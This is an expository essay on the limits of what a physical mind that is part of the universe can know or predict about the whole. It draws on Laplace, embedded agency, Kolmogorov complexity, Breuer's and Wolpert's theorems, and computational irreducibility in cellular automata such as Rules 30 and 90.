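# Lossy models and bounded minds: what a part of the universe can know about the whole

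## What is the argument that a physical mind can have only approximate models?

Anything that reasons about the universe is also part of it. A brain or a computer is made of the same kinds of particles as the stars and oceans it represents, and it is far smaller than the universe. Several writers have concluded that these facts limit what such a reasoner can know. Some of the limits are modest, such as the fact that nobody can list the position of every molecule in the air. In the most ambitious version of the argument, a physical mind can have only models that leave out detail, and no such model is exactly true, so people have no good grounds for claims about the fundamental structure of the world. That structure consists of the entities, relations and laws on which everything else depends and which depend on nothing further.

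### Minds outside the world and minds inside it

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind without such limits. It would know, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing in it, and be vast enough "to submit this data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to it, and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace did not think that people could become like it. Astronomy, the best of human science in his day, gave only "a feeble idea" of this intelligence, and the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. He gave it no body or location, so the question of where it would keep all its data does not come up.

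*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, treats that question as central. It compares two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he always knows what a given game would do with given inputs. He does not need to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

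An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models, and is smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Those parts can change while she thinks. They infer from her smaller size that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her world.

An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of that environment and work out the consequences of every action open to it. If it does not know which environment it is in, it can model all the candidates and rule out those that its observations contradict. The standard Bayesian account of learning works this way, usually assuming that the true environment is among the candidates, which is called realizability. Emmy is smaller than her world and also part of it, so she can do none of these things in any straightforward way. As Demski and Garrabrant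 put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formal mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, which makes the agent more powerful than any world it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. The paper also examines variants in which the agent's actions follow the same rules as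 its observations.

### Lossless and lossy descriptions

If Emmy cannot store her world item by item, she needs a shorter description. Shortening a description sometimes costs detail and sometimes costs nothing.

A one-line program that prints "01" 500,000 times produces a string of a million alternating bits, 010101 and so on. The program is far shorter than the string, since the number 500,000 takes only 19 binary digits, yet anyone who has the program can recover every bit. A representation with this property is lossless, however short it is. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) states the condition that one can completely reconstruct the original message from the description.

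JPEG, a common format for photographs, discards some of the picture's detail. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into numbers that record its coarse and fine patterns, and rounds those numbers off. The file typically shrinks by a factor of ten to twenty, according to the Library of Congress's *JPEG Image Encoding Family*. The rounding loses detail because two slightly different blocks can end up as the same stored numbers. No later software can restore the original with certainty, because several originals fit the file. A model in a head or a textbook is lossy in the same sense, meaning that nobody can recover from it the full detail of the thing it represents.

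The standard measure of how short a lossless description can be is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a translator can be added to the front of the program. The first n binary digits of π look random, yet their complexity grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, because a short program can generate them and the only part of it that grows with n is the number of digits to print.

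Grünwald and Vitányi show by counting that most strings can't be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, and each description yields at most one string. The share of n-bit strings with such a description is therefore below 2^−k. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has an exact description more than ten bits shorter than itself. So a typical record of a million fair coin tosses has no exact description much shorter than itself. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the record of a long run of tosses can be compressed to about 47 percent of its length, but no further. The length of an exact description thus depends on how regular the thing is as well as how large it is.

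When an exact description would be too long, a mind can use a less detailed one. Coarse-graining means grouping many detailed states, or microstates, into one less detailed state, or macrostate. For example, ten coins tossed in a row have 1,024 possible arrangements of heads and tails, but a record of only the number of heads has eleven possible values, from zero to ten. The record "five heads" covers 252 arrangements and doesn't specify which one occurred. The temperature of the air in a room is also a coarse-grained description, compatible with an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules. Some ways of discarding detail are more useful than others. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an essay on Emmy's predicament, defines abstraction as throwing away information while still being able to make reliable predictions about some aspects of the system.

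### The argument in five steps

In a 2014 essay, the online writer shminux applied the vocabulary of compression to physics. The essay addresses a puzzle made famous by the physicist Eugene Wigner, the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in describing nature. Platonists respond that mathematical objects exist apart from the physical world. shminux instead supposes that only the physical universe is real, and that a small part of it can predict the rest at least somewhat. Such a part, an agent, contains a model of some larger part of the universe, such as the earth and the sun, and uses the model to choose its actions, such as waking at sunrise. Migrating birds do this by instinct, and a ship's captain who follows the birds does it with maps, tables and arithmetic. shminux considers this a difference in cognition, not evidence for a separate realm of mathematical objects.

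Newton's laws, in shminux's view, are a lossy compression of how a thrown rock falls and how planets go around the sun, much as a JPEG is a lossy compression of a photograph. They let a tiny part of the universe predict a much larger part, with some loss of accuracy. On this view, mathematics is effective because the universe is predictable, and its effectiveness needs no further explanation. In a wholly unpredictable universe, no subsystem could contain even a coarse model of a larger system, and there would be no agents or even simple life.

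Readers of the essay objected to the comparison. One thought that people who say the universe runs on mathematics are making a stronger claim, that a lossless compression exists. This would be a theory of everything, with simple laws from which one could in principle predict every aspect of the world. Another thought that a physical theory is less like a compressed video, which is still a video, than like a short program that generates a sequence of numbers.

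The essay is about the status of mathematics, not truth in general, but combined with Emmy's predicament it suggests the following general argument.

1. A mind is a physical part of the world, and it is smaller than the world.
2. A part of the world cannot simulate the whole world.
3. So every model of the world that a mind can hold discards detail.
4. So no model that a mind can hold is the exact truth about the world.
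5. So claims about the fundamental structure of the world are unsupported.

Step 1 is a premise about what minds are that rules out an intelligence with no location, such as Laplace's. Step 2 generalizes the point about Emmy's head. *The territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps*, a forum post about how models relate to reality, makes this point in terms of maps, saying that because of embedded agency, "no embedded map can contain the entire territory". Step 3 applies the word "lossy" to everything such a mind can hold, from a weather forecast to a theory of matter. Step 4 relies on the idea that a picture with parts missing is not exact.

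The move to step 5 is the least obvious, but a defender might justify it by analogy with the JPEG file. Several different originals can produce the same file, so a person who has only the file cannot tell which original it came from. If every physical theory is like such a file, then several different fundamental structures might underlie the best theory anyone has, and no one could tell from the theory's success which structure is the real one. Some who accept this adopt instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe a hidden reality.

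### State, law and consequences

The words "world", "model" and "detail" in these steps can refer to a system's state, its law or the consequences of the two. The state is the system's complete arrangement at one time. The law is the rule by which one state leads to the next, or to probabilities for the next. The consequences are what follows from the law and a starting state, and they may take a lot of computation to work out even for someone who knows both. Laplace's intelligence has all three. It gets the law from knowing the forces, the state from knowing the positions (strictly, it would need the velocities too), and the consequences from its power of analysis.

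A toy world shows how much the law, the state and the consequences can differ in size. It is a row of a million cells, each black or white, and every cell changes color at each tick of a clock. The law takes one sentence. The state takes a million bits, and by the counting argument almost every possible row has no exact description much shorter than that. The consequences are easy to work out, because after any even number of ticks the row looks as it did at the start. If each cell's next color instead depended in a complicated way on its neighbors' colors, the law might still fit in a sentence and the state would still take a million bits, but working out the row after a billion ticks might be very laborious.

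Real physics has the same division. *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, the physicist James Hartle's contribution to a 1995 workshop on the limits of knowledge, gives the example of a long table of the planets' positions over the last hundred years. Newton's theory compresses the table into two much shorter strings, one that states the theory and one that gives the planets' positions and velocities at a single time. For the whole universe, the second string would be Laplace's list of a position and a velocity for every particle, which Hartle estimates would be "vastly longer than a few treatises on Newtonian mechanics". Computation is a separate obstacle. Even with the exact law and starting state, computing the motion of each of the 10^22 particles in a gas faster than the gas itself moves was well beyond the computers of the time. Hartle adds that testing is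 also limited, because people arrive at laws by induction and can check only some of what the laws predict.

Alexis Clairaut's prediction of the return of Halley's comet, which Laplace recounts, succeeded on all three counts. Clairaut had the law of gravitation. He needed to know very little about the state of the universe, chiefly the state of the comet and of Jupiter and Saturn, the two large planets that disturb its path. Working out the consequences took what Laplace calls "immense calculations", which put the comet's closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet made that approach within weeks of the predicted date.

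Wigner, in an extract reprinted in *Classic texts* (2003), regarded the division between state and law as a human invention. The world is too complicated for the human mind to understand completely, so people assign the complications to "initial conditions" and look for simple laws in what remains. He said this is possible because a fairly small set of initial conditions often contains everything relevant to the events in question, and because the same conditions give the same result wherever and whenever they occur. He also thought the division probably has limits. Cosmology may be one. A physicist who studies an atom can observe how the experiment starts, but the universe has no outside from which its starting conditions could come. Hartle therefore counts a law of the initial condition among the basic laws of physics, along with the laws of motion.

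The steps of the argument differ in whether they concern the state, the law or the consequences. Step 1 concerns the state, of which the mind's own matter is a small portion. Step 2 concerns both the state and the consequences, since a computer simulating the whole world would have to store the world's complete arrangement and work out what comes next. Step 3 concerns models in general, which can be of any of the three kinds. A star catalogue models a state, Newton's law of gravitation is a proposed law, and an eclipse table lists consequences. Step 4 is just as broad. Step 5 mainly concerns the law and the basic entities that obey it. A physicist who holds that all electrons obey a certain equation makes no claim about where each electron is.

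Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which one mind has some of the three without the others. An agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. They call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. A defender of the five steps would have to claim either that such an agent is impossible or that what it knows is not an exactly true model of its world.

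## Can a part of the universe contain a complete description of the whole?

Memory alone is an obstacle to simulating the whole world from inside it. Even a reasoner with unlimited time has to store its description in some part of the world, and any part of a finite world has fewer possible states than the whole.

### Counting states

In a hypothetical world of ten bits, three are an agent's memory and the other seven are everything else. The world has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, while the agent has 2^3 = 8. When the agent's memory reads 101, the other seven bits can be in any of 2^7 = 128 arrangements, so this agent state is compatible with 128 world states. The same is true of each of the agent's other states, which gives 8 × 128 = 1,024 world states in total.

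If an agent occupies m bits of an n-bit world, each agent state is compatible with 2^(n−m) world states. This number depends only on how many bits lie outside the agent. Even when the agent occupies 999,990 bits of a million-bit world, each of its states is compatible with 1,024 world states.

A code does not get around this limit. The agent could let 101 stand for one particular arrangement of all ten bits, but with eight codewords it can name at most eight of the 1,024 states. Keeping a codebook that lists a world state for each codeword does not help either, because the codebook is also part of the world, and if the agent relies on it, its bits count as part of the agent's memory.

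The argument concerns the world's state only, and not its law, which may be short however large the world is.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and random laws.

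After a measurement, the observer's state, such as a pattern of memory bits, represents one or more states of the whole system. Breuer assumes proper inclusion, which means that at least two states of the whole have the observer in the same state but differ elsewhere. *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming (2013)*, which applies the theorem to the universe, describes this roughly as the universe having more degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than any part of it. Breuer also assumes consistency, which means that an observer's state can represent only states of the whole in which the observer is in that state.

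The ten-bit world illustrates the proof. Let W be the world state in which all ten bits are 0, and let V be the state in which the agent's three bits are 0 and the other seven are 1. If an agent state stands for W alone, consistency requires it to be 000, since those are the agent's bits in W. For the same reason, an agent state that stands for V alone must also be 000. But 000 cannot stand for W alone and also for V alone, so the agent cannot have exact records of both.

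The proof uses no facts about the laws of motion, so it applies to many kinds of system. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (Mayburov, 2012) gives an intuitive reason for the result in classical systems: the observer is only a part of the system but has to describe its own state and the state of everything else.

In quantum mechanics, two systems that have interacted can become entangled, which means that measurements on them show correlations that the systems' separate states do not account for. Breuer showed that, as a further consequence of the theorem, an observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and an outside system. A second observer outside both could measure them, but there is no observer outside the universe as a whole.

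Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021) question how much the theorem matters in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*. They accept that nobody can infer the state of a whole system by looking only at the measuring apparatus, but they see no reason to expect that anyone could. Even if the apparatus had enough parts to record everything outside it, nobody could tell from its state alone whether the record was accurate, just as a notebook with a perfect description of a room looks the same after someone has moved the furniture.

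This is a fair objection to the more dramatic readings of the theorem, and it shows that a description can be correct without any guarantee that it is. The agent in the ten-bit world could take 000 to mean W. It would be right whenever the world was in W and wrong in the 127 other states where its memory is also 000. Breuer's theorem allows a record that happens to be exact, but not an observer whose records would be exact in every case.

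Another doubt concerns Breuer's translation of each statement about a system into the set of states in which it is true. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem (2018)* draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam to question whether any formal language can capture everything an observer means by a report of an experience. The counting argument does not need Breuer's translation. It requires only that observers with different accounts of the world be in different physical states, which people who regard minds as physical will usually accept.

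### Getting the information into the memory

Breuer's theorem is about present states, and past states are easier to record. Suppose the agent has five of the world's ten bits and swaps their contents with the other five. Its memory now holds an exact record of how the rest of the world was a moment ago. But the agent's old contents are now outside it, and it has no record of them.

To learn the present state, the agent could copy the other five bits instead. This works if its memory starts blank, at 00000. Afterwards the two halves of the world match, so only 32 world states are possible, and each agent state is compatible with exactly one of them. Proper inclusion fails for this set of states, so Breuer's theorem does not apply. If the memory could have started in any state, copying does not work reliably. Under a law that never merges two different states into one, all 1,024 possibilities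 remain after the interaction, and each agent state is compatible with 32 of them. An exact record of the present therefore requires memory that starts blank, or at least with contents the agent knows.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) worked out limits of this kind for a simple deterministic physics of particles with positions and momenta. An observer in their model is a physical system, and one of its variables, such as position, serves as its record. In one example, the observer and the object are single particles. Each has three possible positions and three possible momenta, which gives it nine possible states. The observer starts at a known position with an unknown momentum. After the two interact, the observer's position reveals the object's earlier position and its present momentum. Each record is therefore compatible with three of the object's nine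 possible states before the interaction and three of the nine after it.

The observer in this example uses only its position as a record, so three records have to cover nine states. If its complete state were the record, there would be enough records to distinguish all the object's states. Gonda and colleagues found that a limit remains even then, if repeating a measurement must give the same result. With only partial information about the initial state of its measuring system, such an observer can learn at most half of the object's variables. The limits are also stricter for learning the object's state after the interaction than for learning its state before. These results depend on how the model's particles can interact, whereas David Wolpert's theorems about prediction hold under any physical laws.

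To interpret its record, the observer in the model also needs to know which interaction took place and what state its measuring system might have started in. Gonda and colleagues treat this as background information that the record need not contain. A real agent would have to store it, which would leave less room for other information.

### Self-description

A complete description of the world has to include the agent that holds it, and so it has to include the description itself. This seems to start an infinite regress, in which the description contains a description of the description, and so on without end. Programmers know how to avoid the regress. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without opening its own file. The same trick works in English:

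> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction, including the quotation marks. The quoted part describes only half of the text, and the reader produces the other half by using the quoted part a second time, so no copy has to contain another copy. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, which implies that a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own code and use it in any further computation.

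A quine prints its own source code, which stays fixed. The complete physical state of the machine running it includes every electron in the chips, so it is far larger than the code. It also changes as the machine prints. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence (2026)* makes a similar point about systems that model themselves using a finite number of stable internal states. Each stable state covers many microscopic ones, so the system cannot tell which microscopic state it is in. The paper attributes this limit to coarse-graining rather than to a logical paradox.

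Logic also imposes limits. An agent with three bits has eight states and 2^8 = 256 yes-or-no properties, since a property can hold in any selection of the eight states. Suppose the agent examines itself by asking questions, and each state goes with one question. It then has eight questions for 256 properties. Georg Cantor's diagonal method produces a property that none of the eight questions tests for. A state has this property exactly when the question that goes with it would get the answer "no" in that state. Each question therefore gives the wrong answer about this property in its own state.

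In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) uses a general form of Cantor's theorem to argue that a system with more than one property cannot express all of its own properties. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) applies a diagonal argument to an observer that can exchange the roles of "yes" and "no", and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The argument is about what a single observation can test. An agent that could read its three bits one after another could determine all 256 properties, but it would need memory outside those bits to record the answers.

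### Worlds that a small part can describe

The counting argument assumes that all of the world's states are possible. Suppose instead that the law and history of the ten-bit world allow only eight states, and that the agent's three bits take a different value in each. Every agent state is then compatible with exactly one world state, so the agent carries complete information about the whole. An agent of m bits can do this only if the world has at most 2^m possible states.

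A part can also hold an exact description if many states are possible but the actual one is very regular. For example, a row of a million cells might alternate between black and white, except for a few hundred cells that form an agent's memory. The memory could hold the message "the colors alternate everywhere except here, and these cells hold this message". The agent needs the quine's method for the last part, because the message has to specify its own cells exactly.

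A state can look irregular and still be compressible, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate. If a deterministic law produced the present state of the world from a simple beginning, then the law, the beginning and the elapsed time together form an exact description of the present. The elapsed time fits in only 203 bits, since the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or roughly 8 × 10^60 Planck times (a Planck time is about 5 × 10^−44 seconds).

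Nobody knows whether the actual universe has such a short description. If quantum events are truly random, they keep adding information that no short program could supply. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome occurs, so the whole might have a short description. But an agent describing only the outcomes in its own surroundings would still have to list them.

Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, argue that any physically accurate simulation of a universe becomes more complex as the universe's entropy, roughly its disorder, increases. A computer smaller than the universe it simulates, and obeying the same laws, would eventually run out of resources. This conclusion is reasonable for a computer that writes out each state in full. But a description that gives only the laws, the initial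 state and the elapsed time grows only as fast as the logarithm of the time. A small computer could hold this description but would not have room to write out the state it describes.

Most states have no short description, for the same reason that most strings can't be compressed much. An agent with a thousand bits of memory can hold any one of fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions, while a world of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 states. The agent can therefore describe fewer than one in 10^300,000 of them exactly. A better code changes which states get short descriptions, but it can't raise the limit on how many do. A typical state is incompressible in this sense, where "typical" refers to a count of all possible states. A world that began simply and follows a simple deterministic law need not be in a typical state.

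Counting also doesn't rule out complete descriptions in an infinite world. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number n pairs with the even number 2n. Suppose the world is an endless row of colored cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent is the even-numbered cells. If each cell 2n has the same color as cell n, so that cell 2 matches cell 1 and cell 4 matches cell 2, the agent contains a copy of the entire row, including itself.

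But such a row is a special case. Changing only the color of cell 1 would make the copy wrong without changing the agent. Breuer's proof does not require the system to be finite, so if both rows are possible, the agent cannot tell them apart.

### How much a brain can hold

Physics limits how much information a finite object, such as a brain or a computer, can store. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper bound on the information in a region of space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, holds at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimeters, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

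The brain's usable memory is much smaller. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores what it learns mainly in its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat and colleagues (2024) measured synapses in one region of the rat brain and estimated that each can store 4.1 to 4.6 bits. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each stores about as much as a rat's, the brain can store on the order of 10^15 bits.

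The brain's synapses can hold far too little information to describe the brain's own microscopic state. The entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature, a rough stand-in for a brain, corresponds to about 6 × 10^26 bits. Someone who knew the water's temperature and pressure would still need that much information to specify the arrangement of its molecules. The synapses could hold less than one part in a hundred billion of it.

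In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the matter and radiation in the observable universe can store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity stores information too. He also estimated that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. Even the lower storage figure is 10^75 times a brain's 10^15 bits. Better engineering could not make a brain-sized object store that much, because a sphere of that size can hold at most about 10^68 bits, and it would then be a black hole with more than seven times the mass of the earth.

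Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head holds in a restricted form. No brain or computer can store the universe's state item by item, or have a memory that would identify its exact state no matter what that state was. Whether a brain could hold an exact description of the universe's actual state depends on how compressible that state is. Even an agent that held such a description might have no way to check it. So step 3 of the argument, that every model a mind can hold discards detail, does not follow from the small size of minds alone. Even for models of the world's state, it needs the further premise that the actual state has no exact description short enough to fit.

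## Can a part of the universe predict the whole before it happens?

To predict the future from an exact description of the present, an agent has to work out what follows from that state and the laws of nature. A prediction that arrives after the event is of little use. Unlike Laplace's intelligence, an embedded agent is limited by speed, because it computes with physical parts that take time to change. Its answers can also affect the world it is trying to predict, because they are events in that world.

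### A question that every predictor gets wrong

David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived a limit on prediction just from the fact that a predictor's answers are events in the world. He starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history covers every moment and includes every scientist and computer. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, including its program, data and the question it has to answer. The answer function (Wolpert's "conclusion function") gives its yes-or-no answer in each history. The definition doesn't specify how the device gets from the setup to the answer, so it covers a laptop, a person with a telescope and machines more powerful than any ordinary computer.

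A device is reliable on a question if at least one of its setups gives the correct answer in every possible history with that setup. To predict a quantity with many possible values, such as tomorrow's temperature, the device must be reliable on every question of the form "Will it be 15 degrees?"

Suppose a universe has only four possible histories. In each, a forecaster asks one of two questions about tomorrow's weather and then answers it.

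| History | Question | Weather | Forecaster's answer | Correct answer to "Is your answer no?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it rain? | Rain | Yes | No |
| 2 | Will it rain? | Dry | No | Yes |
| 3 | Will it be dry? | Rain | No | Yes |
| 4 | Will it be dry? | Dry | Yes | No |

The forecaster is right about the weather in all four histories. But the last column is by definition the opposite of the forecaster's answer, so the same answers are always wrong as replies to "Is your answer no?" More histories, different laws of physics or a cleverer forecaster would not change this. Wolpert concludes that for every device there is some yes-or-no question on which no setup guarantees a correct answer.

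Wolpert shows that the question can take the form of an ordinary question about the physical future. Suppose the universe is classical and deterministic, and a computer displays "yes" or "no" at noon. Take every possible state of the universe at noon in which the display shows "yes", let the laws of physics carry each one forward to midnight, and call the resulting set of midnight states H. The computer must answer whether the universe at midnight will be in a state outside H, which is a question only about the arrangement of matter at midnight. If the laws never merge two states into one, as in classical mechanics, the midnight state is in H exactly when the display showed "yes" at noon, so either answer is wrong. More computing time does not help. Loading the correct answer into the computer's memory beforehand does not help either, because the display will still show the other one.

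Wolpert says that in this limited sense Laplace was wrong about prediction, even for a classical universe without chaos. The argument does not apply to the intelligence Laplace described, but only because its answers are not events in the universe. The proof also works for questions about the past, so it applies to recording devices and memories as well as predictors.

A related theorem shows that if two forecasting computers can be set up independently of each other, at most one can reliably predict the other. Suppose Ann and Bob each have such a computer. If Ann's can reliably predict Bob's, she can choose a setup that makes its answer the opposite of his, since that is the correct reply to "Will Bob's computer answer no?" If Bob's can reliably predict Ann's, he can choose a setup that makes its answer the same as hers. Both can't be true, because if Ann and Bob chose these setups at the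 same time, the two answers would have to be both opposite and equal.

Both computers can still partly succeed. Wolpert worked out a case in which each computer has two setups, and Ann and Bob choose between them independently and with equal probability. Each computer could then always answer one of its two questions about the other computer correctly, but would do no better than chance on the remaining question. They cannot both do better than this.

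### Questions that predictors can get right

Wolpert's theorem rules out a device that is reliable on every question, but a device can still be reliable on many. The four-history universe has sixteen different yes-or-no questions, because a question can have either answer in each history. For any given device, the theorem rules out only one of the sixteen. The forecaster in the table can guarantee correct answers to seven of them. If it had a separate setup for each history, the same pattern of answers would be enough for fifteen.

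That last device would succeed because choosing its setup would amount to choosing which history happens. Wolpert uses a similar device to prove that, for any quantity, some device is reliable on it. The device is like a gardener who, when asked whether the lawn will stay dry, turns on the sprinkler and answers "no". So the proof does not show that anyone could build a device that predicts the weather without controlling it. Whether anyone could depends on the laws of physics and on how much the device can find out.

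Many predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, do not affect what they predict, but others do. Suppose a man is told every morning whether he will order tea or coffee, and then orders the other. No prediction he hears can be correct, although one kept from him in a sealed envelope can be. The question "Is your answer no?" has no correct yes-or-no answer, even in a sealed envelope, because it is about the answer itself rather than anyone's reaction to it.

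A prediction can also be correct because it accounts for how people will react to it. Suppose some drivers avoid a bridge when they expect a crowd, so that if planners announce that p percent of drivers will take it, 80 − 0.6p percent do. If the planners announce 70 percent, only 38 percent take the bridge, but if they announce 50 percent, 50 percent do. Wolpert makes this point in a footnote rejecting an earlier claim that a prediction about a person cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines, deals with this kind of feedback.

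### A computer that simulates its own universe

In a self-simulation, a computer inside a universe computes the state of that whole universe, including itself. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that this is possible under certain assumptions, although it seems to face the same endless regress as a description of the world that includes itself. The journal version, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, came out in November 2025, and Wolpert revised the paper again in March 2026.

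In Wolpert's model, the universe consists of a computer and its surroundings, and time passes in separate steps. The surroundings have a finite number of possible states, but the computer can add any finite amount of memory as needed. The law is deterministic and computable, so some program can work out the state of the universe after any number of steps. The computer is universal, so it can run any program, and it can read in the initial state of its surroundings. Wolpert does not claim that the actual universe meets these conditions. The model's "universe" can also be an isolated region, described in less than full detail.

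To work out the state of the universe at step 1,000, the program needs the initial state of everything, including its own code in the computer's memory. Wolpert deals with this by using Kleene's recursion theorem, the general result behind quines. Suppose Q is a computable task with two inputs, x and a program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that, given x, produces the result of Q for x and e itself:

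T_e(x) = Q(x, e),

where T_e(x) is the output of program e on input x.

Wolpert's task is to compute the state of the universe at a chosen step from the initial state of the surroundings and the computer's starting program. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that does this for a universe in which the computer starts with that same program. If the real computer starts with it, the output describes the real universe at the chosen step, including the computer's own memory. The program works for every initial state of the surroundings, but a different step may require a different program.

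Wolpert's simplest honest example uses a counter. Suppose the surroundings are three bits that start as 101 and all flip at every step, and the aim is to find the state of the universe at step 5. The computer works in isolation from its surroundings. Its memory starts with three entries:

5, 101, 0

These are the step to describe, a copy of the initial surroundings and a counter. At each step the computer adds one to the counter and does nothing else. At step 5 its memory reads:

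5, 101, 5

By now the surroundings are 010. The complete state of the universe at step 5 consists of these three memory entries, the internal state of the computer's processor, which can go by the name r, and the surroundings 010. The computer now adds r to its memory, makes a second copy of 101 and works out what five flips do to it. Some time later, perhaps at step 30, its memory reads:

5, 101, 5, r, 010

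This is the complete state of the universe at step 5, including the computer. Wolpert calls the method a mild form of cheating, because the computer does nothing but count until the moment it is supposed to describe. It would be worse cheating to wait until step 5 and then copy the surroundings by looking at them, but he excludes this by requiring isolation. He also gives a version in which the computer works continually and writes out one complete state after another, each later than the moment it describes.

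The example works because the computer uses more memory at the end than it did at step 5, so the later memory has room for the earlier one. The computer also needs room for a full copy of its surroundings, which a brain does not have, however long it waits. Wolpert's result refutes the claim that a part can never simulate the whole, but it does not show that an agent much smaller than its world can do so.

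### Why the simulation is always late

Wolpert also proved that a self-simulation always finishes after the moment it describes. His definition requires the computer to stop when it finishes, with only the result in its memory. Suppose a computer could finish describing step 5 by step 5. Its memory at step 5 would then consist only of an encoding of the surroundings and the memory itself at that step. If the surroundings have at least two possible states, there is something to record about them, so this encoding is longer than the memory alone. The memory would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

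A computer cannot avoid the delay by working faster, because time in the proof is counted in the computer's own steps. If it completes more steps by a given moment, it also has more of its own steps to simulate.

Wolpert argues that a more compact encoding would not help. If the memory contains a description of itself, which contains another description, and so on, a short program could represent the endless series, but any program unpacking that series would never finish.

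The method of the self-printing program is another way around this limit. Suppose the computer works out by step 3 that the surroundings at step 5 will be 010. It then stops with this message in its memory: "At step 5 the surroundings are 010, and the computer has stopped with exactly this message in its memory." At step 5 the message is true and complete, and a reader could use it to write out the full state. The method works because a stopped computer is very easy to predict. It is consistent with Wolpert's proof, which concerns a state written out in a standard code. In special cases, then, the computer can finish a description of the whole in time, though it cannot finish a written-out copy.

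### Processes without shortcuts

The delay applies to a computer that simulates itself along with everything else. It does not limit how early the computer can predict just its surroundings. The three bits in the example alternate between 101 and 010, so their state a million steps ahead is obvious at once.

In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes have no shortcut of this kind. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) describes computational irreducibility as the phenomenon that predicting the outcome of a sufficiently sophisticated process takes at least as much computational effort as the process itself. Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules.

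Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbors is black. Running this rule for 1,024 steps from a single black cell takes about a million cell updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the row has just two black cells, each that many places from the starting cell, one to the left and one to the right. Anyone who knows this can write down row 1,024 immediately. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) describes a shortcut for Rule 158 too. Its rows follow one repeating pattern at odd steps and another at even steps.

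Rule 30 is almost as short. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbor is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is black. The pattern that grows from one black cell looks random in the middle. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in the center column are black, about half. He asks whether finding the nth cell of the column takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, he announced the prizes in 2019 and offered $10,000 for each of three questions about the column.

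Parts of the Rule 30 pattern are much easier to predict. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* notes that the diagonals on the left side eventually repeat. Someone who has found the repeating part of a diagonal can predict a cell on it a trillion steps ahead without computing the rows in between. So a process that seems irreducible as a whole can still have predictable parts.

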